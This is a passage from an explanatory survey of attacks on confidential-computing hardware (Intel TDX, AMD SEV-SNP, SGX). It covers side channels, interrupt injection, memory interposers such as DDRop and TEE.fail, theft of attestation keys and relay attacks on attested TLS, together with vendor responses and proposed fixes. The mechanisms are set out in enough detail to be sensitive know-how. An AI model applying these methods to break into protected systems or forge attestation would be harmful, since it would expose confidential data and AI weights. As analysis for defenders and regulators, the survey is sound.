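Two widely used cryptographic libraries, wolfSSL and OpenSSL, produced *k* by cutting down a longer random number. How many times one loop ran depended on the highest bits of *k*. On one standard curve, a rare loop count revealed 15 bits of *k*, but occurred in only about one signature in 70,000. Wilke and colleagues showed that on some curves a host that counts instructions can exploit this leak, which earlier researchers had noticed but considered negligible.

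After the researchers reported both attacks in October 2023, Intel began fixing the flaw in the time check. It declined to change the TDX module to stop instruction counting, and referred developers to its guidance on writing software that doesn't leak. WolfSSL fixed its code, and OpenSSL acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix.

In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues report that version 1.5.06 of the TDX module stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time, but they also present new ones. They found that an ordinary instruction for clearing cache lines bypasses Intel's protections and can reveal activity anywhere in a VM's memory. They used it to recover a complete AES key from 8,986 encryptions, though the AES code was of a type notorious for leaking, which OpenSSL disables by default. More worryingly, they combined this technique with single-stepping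 to extract the secret behind one-time login codes from a single observation.

*Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX*, a talk about the countermeasure, reports that Intel's own researchers and external researchers separately found two different ways around the early version before Intel strengthened it.

### Reading the processor's own counters

Processors count events such as cache misses and completed branches, mainly so that programmers can find out why their software is slow. An attacker can use these counters instead of timing measurements, which are often less precise.

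*PMUSpill* (2022) used performance counters to leak secrets from SGX. According to *Lost in the Pages* (2025), Gast and colleagues' CounterSEVeillance attack found that the hypervisor could still read 228 counters on SEV-SNP. A hostile hypervisor could use them to infer what was happening inside the VM. For instance, if it reads the counters after every step, it can tell which way the program went at a branch.

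On TDX, even counters that measure the host's own activity can change with what a VM does. Hornetz and colleagues checked 436 of them on a recent Xeon processor while the host made a forbidden read. Seventy changed with the VM's activity when host and VM shared a core, and 33 did so when the two ran on different cores. In an attack on the same leaky type of AES code, the timing method succeeded 99.4% of the time with 2,000 encryptions for each test value. With a counter, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with only 100 encryptions per value.

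### Changing what a TEE does

A company already knows what its own workload contains, so a regulator checking the company's report on its computing might not worry much about these leaks unless they expose a signing key. An attack that alters a VM after attestation would be more useful to a company that wanted to cheat, because the signed hash would still match the approved software even though the VM was now doing something else.

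A host can also alter a VM through interrupts. The host needs them to tell the VM that a timer has run out or that data has arrived, and the VM responds by pausing its work and running a short routine called a handler. *Heckler* (2024) showed that a host can send interrupts the VM has no reason to expect, timed so that the handler changes the interrupted program's data. The attack bypassed the password checks of common Linux login tools on both SEV-SNP and TDX, and it stayed within AMD's and Intel's own threat models.

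In *WeSee*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) found an interrupt on SEV-SNP that is even more useful to an attacker. AMD had added it to help a VM communicate with the hypervisor, and its handler copies data between the two. A hostile hypervisor could trigger it at the wrong moment and make the VM copy data of the attacker's choosing. The team stole a web server's encryption keys, changed a VM's firewall rules and opened a command line with full administrator rights.

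Both attacks exploited how the VM's operating system reacted to interrupts, so Linux updates could block particular attack routes without new hardware. SEV-SNP also has optional modes that restrict which interrupts a host can send, but the VM's operating system has to support them.

*CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2024) showed that a host could alter a VM on SEV-SNP by undoing what the VM had just written. A newly written value normally sits in the cache before it goes to main memory. The host could interrupt the VM during that interval and discard modified cache lines, so that the VM continued with the old value. Suppose a login program sets an error count to 0 and changes it to 1 when someone enters a wrong password. If the host undoes the change, the count is still 0 and the program lets the visitor in.

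AMD intended SEV-SNP to ensure that a VM always reads back the value it last wrote, but CacheWarp broke this protection without physical access. Zhang and colleagues used it to log into a server without a password, gain administrator rights and recover an entire RSA private key. The attack didn't depend on unusual features of the VM's software. The researchers built a prototype software defence but argued that such defences are difficult because the root cause is in the hardware.

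AMD told the researchers that it had fixed the flaw, according to *CacheWarp*, an Innovations Report press release. "We don't want to rely on the statement that something is secure," said Michael Schwarz, who led the team. The group planned to publish a tool for testing whether a machine has the flaw.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in how TDX moved running VMs between machines. A hostile host at the destination could mark a protected VM as open for debugging after its owner had attested it and sent it confidential data. The host could then read and change everything inside it.

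### Whose job it is to stop side channels

Intel told SGX developers that they were responsible for preventing side-channel attacks, and it excludes leaks through shared processor hardware from the TDX threat model. AMD also leaves side channels out of scope, although it has added protections such as separate branch-prediction records and options for dividing the cache to guard against particular attacks.

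There is a reasonable case for this position. Programs share caches because separate ones would reduce speed or cost more money, and most software has no secrets that would justify either. Careful programming can also prevent leaks. Wilke and colleagues checked six cryptographic libraries for the ECDSA leak, and four used a different method of choosing *k* and did not have it.

The table sorts the main attacks by whether the developer of an application could have prevented them.

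| Attack | Could the application's developer have prevented it? | Who had to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TDXRay on TDX | Yes, with data-oblivious lookups | Application developers |
| Foreshadow on SGX | No | Intel and operating system developers |
| Instruction counting on TDX | Yes, with constant-time code | Application developers |
| Single-stepping on TDX | Only the resulting leaks | Intel |
| Heckler and WeSee | Not in practice | Developers of the VM's operating system |
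| CacheWarp on SEV-SNP | Not in practice | AMD |

The vendors did not use their position to refuse repairs for Foreshadow or CacheWarp. Intel even built defences against single-stepping, which Google's security review of TDX classes as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer behind the main protection. The dispute is about attacks that use shared hardware to observe ordinary software, where the vendors ask too much of developers.

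Making code constant-time usually means rewriting it, which "lift-and-shift" was supposed to avoid. Even the specialists behind wolfSSL and OpenSSL shipped a leak, and the developers of llama.cpp had no obvious reason to treat a vocabulary lookup like cryptography. Sometimes neither the chipmaker nor the software developers take full responsibility for a leak. Intel referred the instruction-counting problem to application developers, but OpenSSL doesn't issue official vulnerability numbers for side channels that need an attacker on the same physical system, as a hostile host always is.

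Attestation doesn't help with this, because the signed hash identifies the software in a VM without showing whether that software leaks. A relying party would need someone to test the exact program it approves, on the type of processor that will run it. Wilke and colleagues found the wolfSSL leak with Microwalk, an automated analysis tool, so this testing is already practical for a cryptographic library. Checking everything in a VM that runs a language model would be much more work.

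## Weaknesses of encrypted memory

The memory encryption in today's server TEEs has two weaknesses. It is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and it does not guarantee freshness, so an old copy of the ciphertext decrypts as well as the current one. Researchers have used the first weakness to steal keys and the second to take over protected VMs. Most of the recent attacks require brief physical access to the machine and equipment that costs about $10 to $1,000.

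### What server TEEs gave up

The original SGX, which Intel built into ordinary PCs, had neither gap. It kept a counter for every block of enclave memory and increased it each time the processor wrote to that block. The encryption used the counter, so storing the same value twice produced different ciphertexts. A checksum also used the counter, so an old copy of the block failed the check.

There are too many counters to fit on the chip, and if they sit in ordinary memory, an attacker can replay them along with the data. SGX therefore needed its tree of checksums, which grows with the memory it covers. Suppose each node covers eight nodes below it and only the top node stays on the chip. Covering 256 MB, or 2²² blocks of 64 bytes, takes eight levels. Covering 1 TB, or 2³⁴ blocks, takes twelve, and most of that tree would be too big for the processor to cache. At Wilke's estimate of 25% extra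 memory, the tree would also take up about 250 GB.

A cheaper option is to keep the checksum and drop the counter, as TDX does in its optional cryptographic integrity mode. The processor stores a tag

t = MAC(K, a, C)

next to each block, where *K* is a secret key, *a* is the address and *C* is the ciphertext. An attacker who changes *C* can't calculate the matching tag. But an attacker who puts back an old *C* together with its old *t* passes the check, because nothing in the formula depends on time.

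The table shows what each design guarantees against someone who can reach the memory modules. Arm CCA is Arm's design for confidential VMs.

| TEE | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SGX (PCs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Yes, but repeated data is visible | No | No |
| TDX, default mode | Yes, but repeated data is visible | No, only against software | No |
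| TDX, cryptographic integrity mode | Yes, but repeated data is visible | Partial | No |
| SEV-SNP | Yes, but repeated data is visible | No, only against software | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip |

The Arm row is the least certain, because Arm sells a design that other companies turn into chips, and outsiders have had little hardware to test. Intel says that server SGX offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers, with no integrity or anti-replay protection, and that it published these limits in 2021.

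### Reading data without decrypting it

The encryption in these server designs works on blocks of 16 bytes. If *P* is the readable data in a block, the ciphertext is

C = E(K, a, P).

Two ciphertexts made with the same key and address are equal exactly when the underlying data is equal. Including the address in the encryption makes identical data look different at different addresses, but it doesn't hide repeated values when a program keeps rewriting the same address.

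Suppose the hospital's software stores whether a patient is on the ward, in a block whose other bytes never change. Someone watching the memory sees only the last column of this table:

| Day | Patient on the ward? | Ciphertext |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | No | 3F… |
| Tuesday | No | 3F… |
| Wednesday | Yes | A8… |
| Thursday | Yes | A8… |
| Friday | No | 3F… |

The observer can see that the field changed on Wednesday and again on Friday. If they also know that the patient was at home on Monday, they can work out that 3F means "no" and A8 means "yes", and then read every other entry without the key.

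The same method works for a field with more than two values, as long as the observer can compile a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. In its account of TEE.fail, Intel says the method applies to "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. A random 16-byte key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many for any dictionary. But programs usually split a key into small pieces when they compute with it, and each piece may have only a few possible values.

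Constant-time code, the usual defence against side channels, doesn't close this leak. In the earlier example, the hospital's software hid the test result *b* by always reading both letter templates, T₀ and T₁, but it still has to store the right one. If it uses the same memory location for every letter, the ciphertext there takes one form for T₀ and another for T₁, which reveals *b*. Programmers can prevent this by mixing a fresh random number into each secret before storing it, but they have to change the code again, and it runs more slowly.

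### From the hypervisor to the memory bus

CipherLeaks, published by Mengyuan Li and colleagues in 2021, was the first attack to exploit this. It needed only a hostile hypervisor, because early SEV-SNP processors let the hypervisor read a VM's ciphertext. Whenever a VM pauses, the processor saves its registers, the small stores it computes with, to encrypted memory at a fixed address. A hypervisor can pause a VM repeatedly and compare the saved ciphertexts. Li and colleagues used this to recover secret keys from constant-time OpenSSL code. AMD responded by adding randomness to the saved registers, but later work found the same leak in the rest of a VM's memory.

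In CipherLeaks, the attacker has to wait for the VM to produce useful ciphertexts. Heracles, published by ETH Zurich researchers in 2025, lets the hypervisor produce them on demand. Because cloud companies need to rearrange memory, SEV-SNP allows the hypervisor to have AMD's firmware move a VM's pages. The firmware decrypts each page and encrypts it again for its new address. A hostile hypervisor can use this to get known and unknown data encrypted for the same address. If the ciphertexts match, so does the data, which lets the attacker test guesses about a secret.

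AMD responded by adding ciphertext hiding to its more recent server processors. When the hypervisor tries to read a VM's private memory, the processor returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext, much as TDX already did. This is a good fix for software attacks, but it only blocks reads that go through the processor, and an interposer captures the ciphertext outside it. TEE.fail extracted keys from AMD machines with ciphertext hiding turned on, The Hacker News reported.

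Physical observation used to look too expensive to worry most customers. Earlier researchers had put the equipment cost at around $170,000. WireTap, published in 2025 by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue, cut it to about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The team built an interposer for DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in servers, and used it to record traffic without altering it.

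A hostile host can make the recording much more useful because it can control where an enclave's data sits and when the enclave runs. It can then watch known values pass through the address that will later hold secret ones. WireTap used this method to compile a dictionary for the SGX enclave that signs attestation reports. The signing code handles *k*, the random number behind an ECDSA signature, in small pieces, so the dictionary was enough to recover *k* and from it the signing key. The attack did not require a bug in the enclave's software.

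### Memory that misreports its size

Unlike passive attackers, who can only read memory, active attackers change how it behaves. The simplest way is to give the processor a false description of the memory.

Memory modules have carried a small chip with a digital data sheet since the late 1990s, as heise online's *BadRAM* explains. When a computer starts, it reads the module's capacity from that chip. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) showed in *BadRAM* that a wrong data sheet can make two addresses lead to the same physical cells. If the data sheet of a 16 GB module lists 32 GB, for example, the processor assigns addresses for all 32 GB, but the upper half has no memory of its own. Address *x* + 16 GB then leads to the same cells as address *x* and is called its alias.

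SEV-SNP's ownership table records rights by address, so it doesn't protect against aliases. It may list the hospital's VM as the owner of *x* and the hypervisor as the owner of *x* + 16 GB, even though both addresses lead to the same page. The hypervisor can then change the hospital's page by writing to the second address. It lacks the key, so it can't encrypt data of its choice, but it can save an old ciphertext and restore it later.

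An attacker can use this to fake attestation. The attacker starts a genuine VM, copies the protected fingerprint that SEV-SNP computes for it, then starts a VM with a backdoor and replaces its fingerprint with the copied one. The Ars Technica article *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* reports that a server administrator could do this in minutes with about $10 of hardware, or in some cases with software alone. The attack failed against server SGX and TDX because, Wilke explains, they check for aliases when the machine starts.

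AMD added start-up checks to its firmware. Its bulletin, reproduced in Vulners' *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, rates the flaw as medium severity. That seems low for an attack that can make a backdoored VM pass attestation.

Whether BadRAM counts as a physical attack depends partly on the company that made the memory. Manufacturers are supposed to lock the data sheet against changes, but some don't. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes a follow-up called Download More RAM, in which researchers from Birmingham and Durham rewrote the data sheet with a script. They used the aliases to take data from protected enclaves in Windows 11. The researchers estimate that product lines with an unlocked chip make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory. They attacked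 Windows computers, not TEE servers, but anyone who relies on a server without BadRAM fixes should find out whether its memory modules are locked.

### Aliases that appear after start-up

A start-up check finds only the aliases that exist at start-up. Battering RAM, which several of the BadRAM researchers published in 2025, uses an interposer that costs less than $50 and passes all traffic through unchanged until the check is over. The attacker then flips a switch to make the interposer redirect some addresses to others.

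Keysight reports that the attack gave full read and write access to SGX enclaves in plaintext, but led to false attestation on SEV-SNP. The results differ because server SGX encrypts the memory of all enclaves with one key, while SEV-SNP gives each VM its own. On SGX, an attacker can record the ciphertext of a victim's page, assign the same address to their own enclave, and put the recorded ciphertext back. The attacker's enclave then reads the victim's data as plaintext. On SEV-SNP, the replayed ciphertext decrypts to nonsense, but the attacker can still swap fingerprints as in BadRAM.

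KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the team work, suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get the necessary access, and says that the attack leaves no trace. The attack's one large limitation, which The Hacker News (2025) also noted, was that it worked only on machines with DDR4 memory, while TDX runs on newer servers with DDR5.

Intel pointed customers with newer processors to its cryptographic integrity mode, which it said could provide additional protection against alias-based attacks. DDRop has since shown the limits of that protection.

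### DDRop

DDR5 sends commands in a new format that makes the address trick impractical. The DDRop interposer, published in September 2026, drops writes instead. When the processor sends new data to memory, the interposer can make the write command look faulty, so the memory module discards it. The interposer can then suppress the resulting error message to the processor. The old data stays in memory, and the processor later reads it back as if it were new.

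CacheWarp, a software attack, had a similar effect on SEV-SNP, but DDRop discards the new values after they have left the processor, which cannot detect the loss.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts at $159 per device when building ten, excluding labour and research. The device takes minutes to install, and the attacker can do everything else through software. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the equipment for TEE.fail was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice.

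DDRop did the most damage on TDX. The researchers used it to attack the page tables, which the TDX module keeps in encrypted memory. When the module sets up a new table, it first fills the space with empty entries. The researchers dropped those writes, so false entries they had prepared in their own protected VM stayed in place. The false entries decrypted correctly because they had been encrypted with that VM's key. The VM could then reach any physical address in the machine, and the technique worked every time.

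If the server uses the default integrity mode, the attacker can overwrite the TDX module's record of whether a victim's VM is open for debugging. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so whatever they write decrypts to random noise, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. Five attempts give a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, chance of at least one success. The host can then copy the VM's memory in readable form and restore the original record. The victim's VM keeps running and its attestation looks normal.

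Cryptographic integrity mode stops this, because the victim's memory fails the integrity check once someone writes to it with the wrong key. But an attacker can still use the correct key to alter the record of their own VM. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own VM and replaced its fingerprint with that of a legitimate one. The TDX module then signed a valid report containing the false fingerprint.

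A host with a DDRop device could therefore present a backdoored VM to the hospital and receive the key to the patient records. A host could obtain the secret test questions that an evaluator sends to a TDX server in the same way. If inspectors kept a register of attestation keys, each tied to a chip they had seen, as suggested earlier, it would not catch this forgery either, because no key has been stolen and the report comes from the registered chip. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had put anything between the chip and its memory since their last visit.

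DDRop has a milder effect on SEV-SNP. It can make a protected AMD VM continue with old data, but the researchers describe the debugging attack and the forged reports only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect on AMD "more limited". A likely reason is that SEV-SNP leaves this level of page tables to the hypervisor and uses the ownership table to catch abuse, so an attacker gains less by corrupting them. BadRAM, by contrast, broke SEV-SNP and failed on TDX, so neither attack shows that one company's design is generally safer.

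The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier interposers had only read data from it. The DDRop team released its board designs and attack code, which makes the evidence fairly easy to check but also makes the attack easier to copy.

### What the vendors fixed and what they left

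The table lists the attacks in this section with the vendors' responses.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CipherLeaks | Control of the hypervisor | AMD randomised the saved registers |
| Heracles | Control of the hypervisor | Ciphertext hiding on newer AMD processors |
| WireTap | Control of the host and a $1,000 interposer | No fix; Intel considers it out of scope |
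| BadRAM | Control of the host and about $10 of hardware, or an unlocked module | AMD added a firmware check |
| Battering RAM | Control of the host and a $50 interposer | No fix; both vendors consider it out of scope |
| DDRop | Control of the host and a $159 interposer | No fix; both vendors consider it out of scope |

AMD treated BadRAM and Battering RAM very differently, although both create memory aliases and can fake attestation on SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD says it plans no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack falls outside its published threat model. The different treatment is consistent with that model, since BadRAM can work through software and Battering RAM can't. But a relying party needs the attestation report to be true, regardless of how someone might falsify it.

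The vendors also have a practical reason for their position, since firmware can do little against these attacks. It can check a module's size once at start-up but can't check every write, and DDRop blocks the message that would report a failure. SC Media notes that no simple software patch is possible. So even if Intel and AMD took responsibility for physical attacks, they could offer customers with current servers little more than advice to guard the building and, on recent Intel processors, to switch on cryptographic integrity.

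When a vendor declares an attack out of scope, customers may not find it in the public catalogue of security flaws, which companies commonly use to decide which machines are unsafe. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in that catalogue, for WireTap or Battering RAM. On the first page of its SEV-SNP white paper, AMD warns more generally that readers should take each description as a goal and not a guarantee.

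A real fix would need new hardware, and researchers have proposed two main routes. One is to bring back freshness checks with overhead low enough for large servers. *SecScale* (2024) proposes letting the processor start using data from memory before the check is finished, which hides much of the delay. The other is to secure the connection between processor and memory, so that an interposer can't alter or replay traffic without detection. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a low-overhead way to do this with a small amount of extra logic in the memory itself. The second route seems to add less work for the processor, but memory manufacturers would have to take part, and some of them have yet to lock the chip that stores a module's size.

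## How attestation was forged and redirected

DDRop got a genuine Intel processor to sign a false report. Stealing the signing key does more damage, because the thief no longer needs the processor and can sign reports for computers that have no TEE. Researchers stole such keys from fully updated Intel servers in 2025. In 2026, another group showed that an attacker can sometimes succeed without forging a report, by presenting a genuine one on the wrong connection.

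### Intel's chain of signatures

When the hospital asks a TDX machine for a report, it receives a document that Intel calls a quote. Three keys stand behind it:

1. Intel's root key. The hospital's software knows the matching public key and trusts it from the start.
2. The provisioning certification key (PCK), which is specific to one machine. Intel vouches for it with a certificate that leads back to the root key. On the server, an Intel-signed SGX enclave called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds the PCK.
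3. The attestation key, which belongs to a second Intel enclave, the quoting enclave. The first enclave signs this key with the PCK.

The TDX module assembles the VM's fingerprint, the firmware versions and the value that the VM wants included, such as the hospital's challenge. The quoting enclave signs all of this with the attestation key. The hospital then has a chain to check:

root key → PCK → attestation key → quote,

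where each arrow is a signature. It also compares the firmware versions with Intel's current list, and the best possible result is "UpToDate".

Each signature shows only that someone with the previous key signed the next item. A thief with a PCK can create a new attestation key on a laptop, sign it with the PCK, and use it to sign a quote with any fingerprint, firmware version and challenge. The quote passes every check because the hospital can't tell whether the attestation key came from the quoting enclave or from the thief. The PCK belongs to one machine, but most relying parties accept a quote from any genuine Intel machine, so the thief can use one stolen key to forge quotes for any number of computers.

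SGX and TDX both depend on this chain, and outsiders have found it hard to study. Sardar, who builds formal models of attestation at TU Dresden, listed incomplete, vague and outdated specifications among the obstacles to modelling TDX (2024).

### How TEE.fail took the keys

Blockchain projects prompted the TEE.fail research. Many of them let anyone join with their own computer, wherever it is, as long as it passes attestation. The projects often acknowledged TEEs' poor security record but argued that the attacks needed laboratory conditions and expensive equipment. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues asked how much a physical attack costs, whether a hobbyist could carry one out, and how users could best defend themselves.

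The TEE.fail team built its interposer for under $1,000, against the earlier estimate of about $170,000. WireTap had reached a similar price on DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail was the first to do so on DDR5, which made it possible to attack TDX. The team used second-hand equipment, including old logic analysers (instruments that record digital signals) not designed for the job. The analysers could record only one of the server's memory channels, so the team changed the operating system to place the enclave's data on that channel.

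The target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave. To sign with ECDSA, its code has to multiply a fixed point *P* on a curve by a secret random number *k*. A common shortcut is to prepare a table of 2ʷ multiples of *P*, cut *k* into pieces of *w* bits, and fetch one table entry for each piece. If *w* is 4, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 fetches.

Because Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, the researchers could compile a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, as in WireTap, and match each fetch against it. They recovered *k* piece by piece this way, then used it to compute the signing key. They report needing to observe only one signing operation.

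The team extracted PCKs from machines in "UpToDate" status. *TEE.fail* calls this the first complete theft of an attestation key from a TDX system in that state. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, the team then forged a quote with nonsensical measurements that still passed as "UpToDate". Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

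### What the stolen keys opened

Chuang and colleagues tested the keys on a non-production copy of BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem. BuilderNet processes millions of dollars each month and uses TDX to prevent a machine's operator from exploiting the transactions people submit. With a forged quote, a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

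Secret Network runs blockchain programs on private data inside SGX, and all its validators share one master key. The researchers used the interposer to read a node's own private key out of its enclave, and that key gave them the network's master key. They deliberately did this without the stolen Intel key. An attacker with an interposer could therefore still take secrets from a customer's enclave even if Intel found a way to protect its two signing enclaves.

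On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding on. This result is narrower than the one on Intel because the keys belonged to software in the VM and can't sign AMD's attestation reports, which come from AMD's security processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a separate software-only attack on the secret behind AMD's attestation keys.

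### A genuine GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also attacked dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running packaged software in TDX virtual machines. Two dstack applications, a programming notebook host and a language model front end, also checked NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers passed that check with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer while running the workload without any TEE protection.

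A relying party checking a confidential VM with an attached GPU receives a report from Intel describing the VM and one from NVIDIA describing a GPU. NVIDIA's report can show that a real GPU is running in confidential mode with approved firmware, but not that this GPU is doing the work. To know that, the relying party has to trust the VM's software to have requested the report from the GPU attached to its own machine. If an attacker forges Intel's report, the approved software may not be running at all, and the attacker's program can supply a report from a GPU elsewhere.

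The attack therefore broke the link between the GPU, the virtual machine and the place where the work was happening. The stolen key was Intel's; NVIDIA's signing key was not extracted, and the GPU's signature was valid. Calling this a break of the GPU's own protections would overstate it, but a relying party still can't tell where its data went. An AI developer who released encrypted weights after checking both reports could be sending them to an ordinary server whose operator can copy them.

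The attack also shows that a company could, in principle, use one compliant GPU server to supply valid reports for a large operation while running its undeclared work on other machines. To detect this, a regulator would have to record each GPU's identity, as well as check that its signature is valid, and notice that the same GPU was attesting for several servers.

### True reports on the wrong connection

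One way to exploit a weak link between an attestation report and a network connection is a diversion attack, in which the attacker redirects a client's connection to a machine whose attestation key the attacker holds. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, notes that this can be any machine in the world and lists TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM as practical examples.

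*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that diversion works because some protocols send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate that names a server. The hospital then learns what kind of machine answered, but not whose it is.

In a relay attack, the attacker passes the hospital's request to a genuine TEE and presents the TEE's report on a connection that the attacker controls. The hospital then sends its records to a different machine from the one it checked. The attacker doesn't need an attestation key because the genuine TEE produces the report.

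"Attested TLS" binds a TEE's report to a connection that uses TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. It does this through a field in the report that the VM can fill with a value of its choice. The binding often happens during the handshake that starts the connection. In this handshake, the client sends gˣ, the server sends gʸ, and both calculate the shared secret gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't do. From this secret and the messages exchanged so far, they derive one key for the rest of the handshake and later another for the data.

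Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven choices for that value with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted was roughly this:

client accepts (*e*, *x*) and TEE issues (*e*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*.

Here *e* is the evidence, *x* is the secret of the client's connection, and *y* is the secret of the connection for which the TEE produced the evidence. If the two secrets can differ, an attacker can sit between the client and the TEE.

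The researchers tested the property at three levels. The secret is gˣʸ at level 1, the client's handshake key at level 2, and the key that encrypts the client's data at level 3. If the property holds at level 3, it also holds at the other two. Level 3 matters most to the hospital because that key protects its records. None of the seven bindings prevented relay attacks.

The seven consisted of four single values and three combinations of them. The single values were the client's random number from the TLS handshake, a separate random number for attestation, a value derived from the client's first message, and the server's public key. The weaknesses of two of them are easy to follow:

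- A random number proves that the report is recent. But the attacker can forward the number to a genuine TEE and get back a report that contains it. The client sees its own number and accepts.
- A public key restricts the connection to whoever has the matching private key. If that key leaks, the attacker can use it together with the TEE's genuine report.

Adding a random number to the public key doesn't remove the second weakness. The hospital's scheme combines a challenge with the VM's new public key in a similar way, so it protects the hospital only while the VM's private key stays secret.

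### Which products were affected

Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, used the TLS random number. Three others combined an attestation random number with the public key: Contrast, from Edgeless Systems; Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data; and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium.

The official entry, CVE-2026-33697, is much narrower than the research. According to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), it covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. It does not cover Meta's or Edgeless's product.

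*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened next. Edgeless Systems published two advisories of its own in July and August 2026 and rated the second critical. Privasys, another affected company, moved to attestation after the handshake in September. The consortium's proof of concept was archived in July. The researchers concluded in September that Contrast and Meta's system were both still vulnerable, although Meta had updated its specification to the combination of random number and public key.

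How much this matters depends on how likely the private key is to leak. *TLS and TEEs*, by the Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accepts the finding but points out that an attacker would first have to extract the key from the TEE. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself.

Sardar and colleagues reply that the key can leak even if no one breaks the TEE's memory protection. Software inside the VM usually generates the key, so a bug or poor random numbers could expose it. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A report signed by the hardware does not show how the VM made its key.

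They also compare severity scores, which run from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-33697 scored 7.5, while AMD gave BadRAM 5.3 and Intel gave TDXdown 2.5. They conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores don't support so strong a claim, because different organisations assigned them, physical attacks tend to score low, and the Cocos attack works only if a key has leaked by some other means. The stronger evidence is that several teams independently built the same kind of protocol and all of their versions were flawed.

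The security company Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system and also missed the relay attack. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, Sardar's explanation is that the audit used no formal methods. But formal methods can miss attacks too, because a proof covers only the attacks and properties included in the model. Sardar had earlier recommended attestation during the handshake as "offering high security via formal verification", and his group had modelled diversion in a previous analysis without finding the relay attack.

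### Revoking keys and listing chips

Intel can revoke a stolen PCK, but someone has to notice the theft first, and a passive interposer changes nothing in memory. Intel's service detected no problem with the machines in TEE.fail. Issuing a new key to the same machine doesn't solve the problem either. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors through microcode, so the owner could steal the new key in the same way.

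In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's support forum, Elod asked how a machine can recover after a PCK leak, how long it takes before relying parties reject the stolen key, and whether a physical audit and a sealed case could be part of recovery. A regulator would want those answers before accepting its first report.

A stricter option is to accept only particular processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of chips known to be in physically secure places, and some blockchain projects have begun to build one. WireTap likewise advises networks to restrict who can join. A list makes a key from an unknown second-hand server useless, which rules out the cheapest attack. It doesn't stop the owner of a listed server from stealing that server's key, but it limits the false reports to that server's identity, much like the register of inspected chips suggested earlier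 for regulators.

### Proving where a machine is

Another group of remedies adds a second signature, from the data centre's operator. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties a VM's quote to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that also records which software started. The relying party compares the measurements that appear in both sets of evidence. If they match, and the TPM's certificate comes from the cloud provider, the VM should be running on that provider's hardware. Flashbots, which operates BuilderNet services, has worked on this design and reports that Intel has announced its own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement.

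*TEE Anchor* (2026) uses a similar idea to show which organisation a machine belongs to. It argues that this also counters relay attacks, because an attacker is unlikely to extract the private key they need from a genuine TEE in a well-guarded building. The argument is reasonable for physical theft of the key, but it doesn't cover the software bugs and weak random numbers that Sardar and colleagues describe.

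All of these schemes trust the operator to sign honestly and keep attackers out of the building. This may be acceptable for the hospital. But if a regulator is checking an AI company that runs its own data centre, the operator is the company being checked, so the second signature would have to come from someone else, such as an inspector who had visited the site.

### Binding the report to the connection

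The most direct remedy for relay attacks is to attest after the handshake is finished. The TEE then includes in its report a value that both ends derive from the completed connection. An attacker in the middle has one connection with the client and another with the TEE. These connections have different secrets, so the value in the report doesn't match the one the client derives. The client must hold back its data until it has checked the report, which adds an exchange of messages.

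Sardar and colleagues favour this approach. They also propose a change to attestation during the handshake, but it reaches only level 2, and they suspect level 3 is impossible there. Sardar writes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that their own specification for attesting after the handshake is still going through formal analysis.

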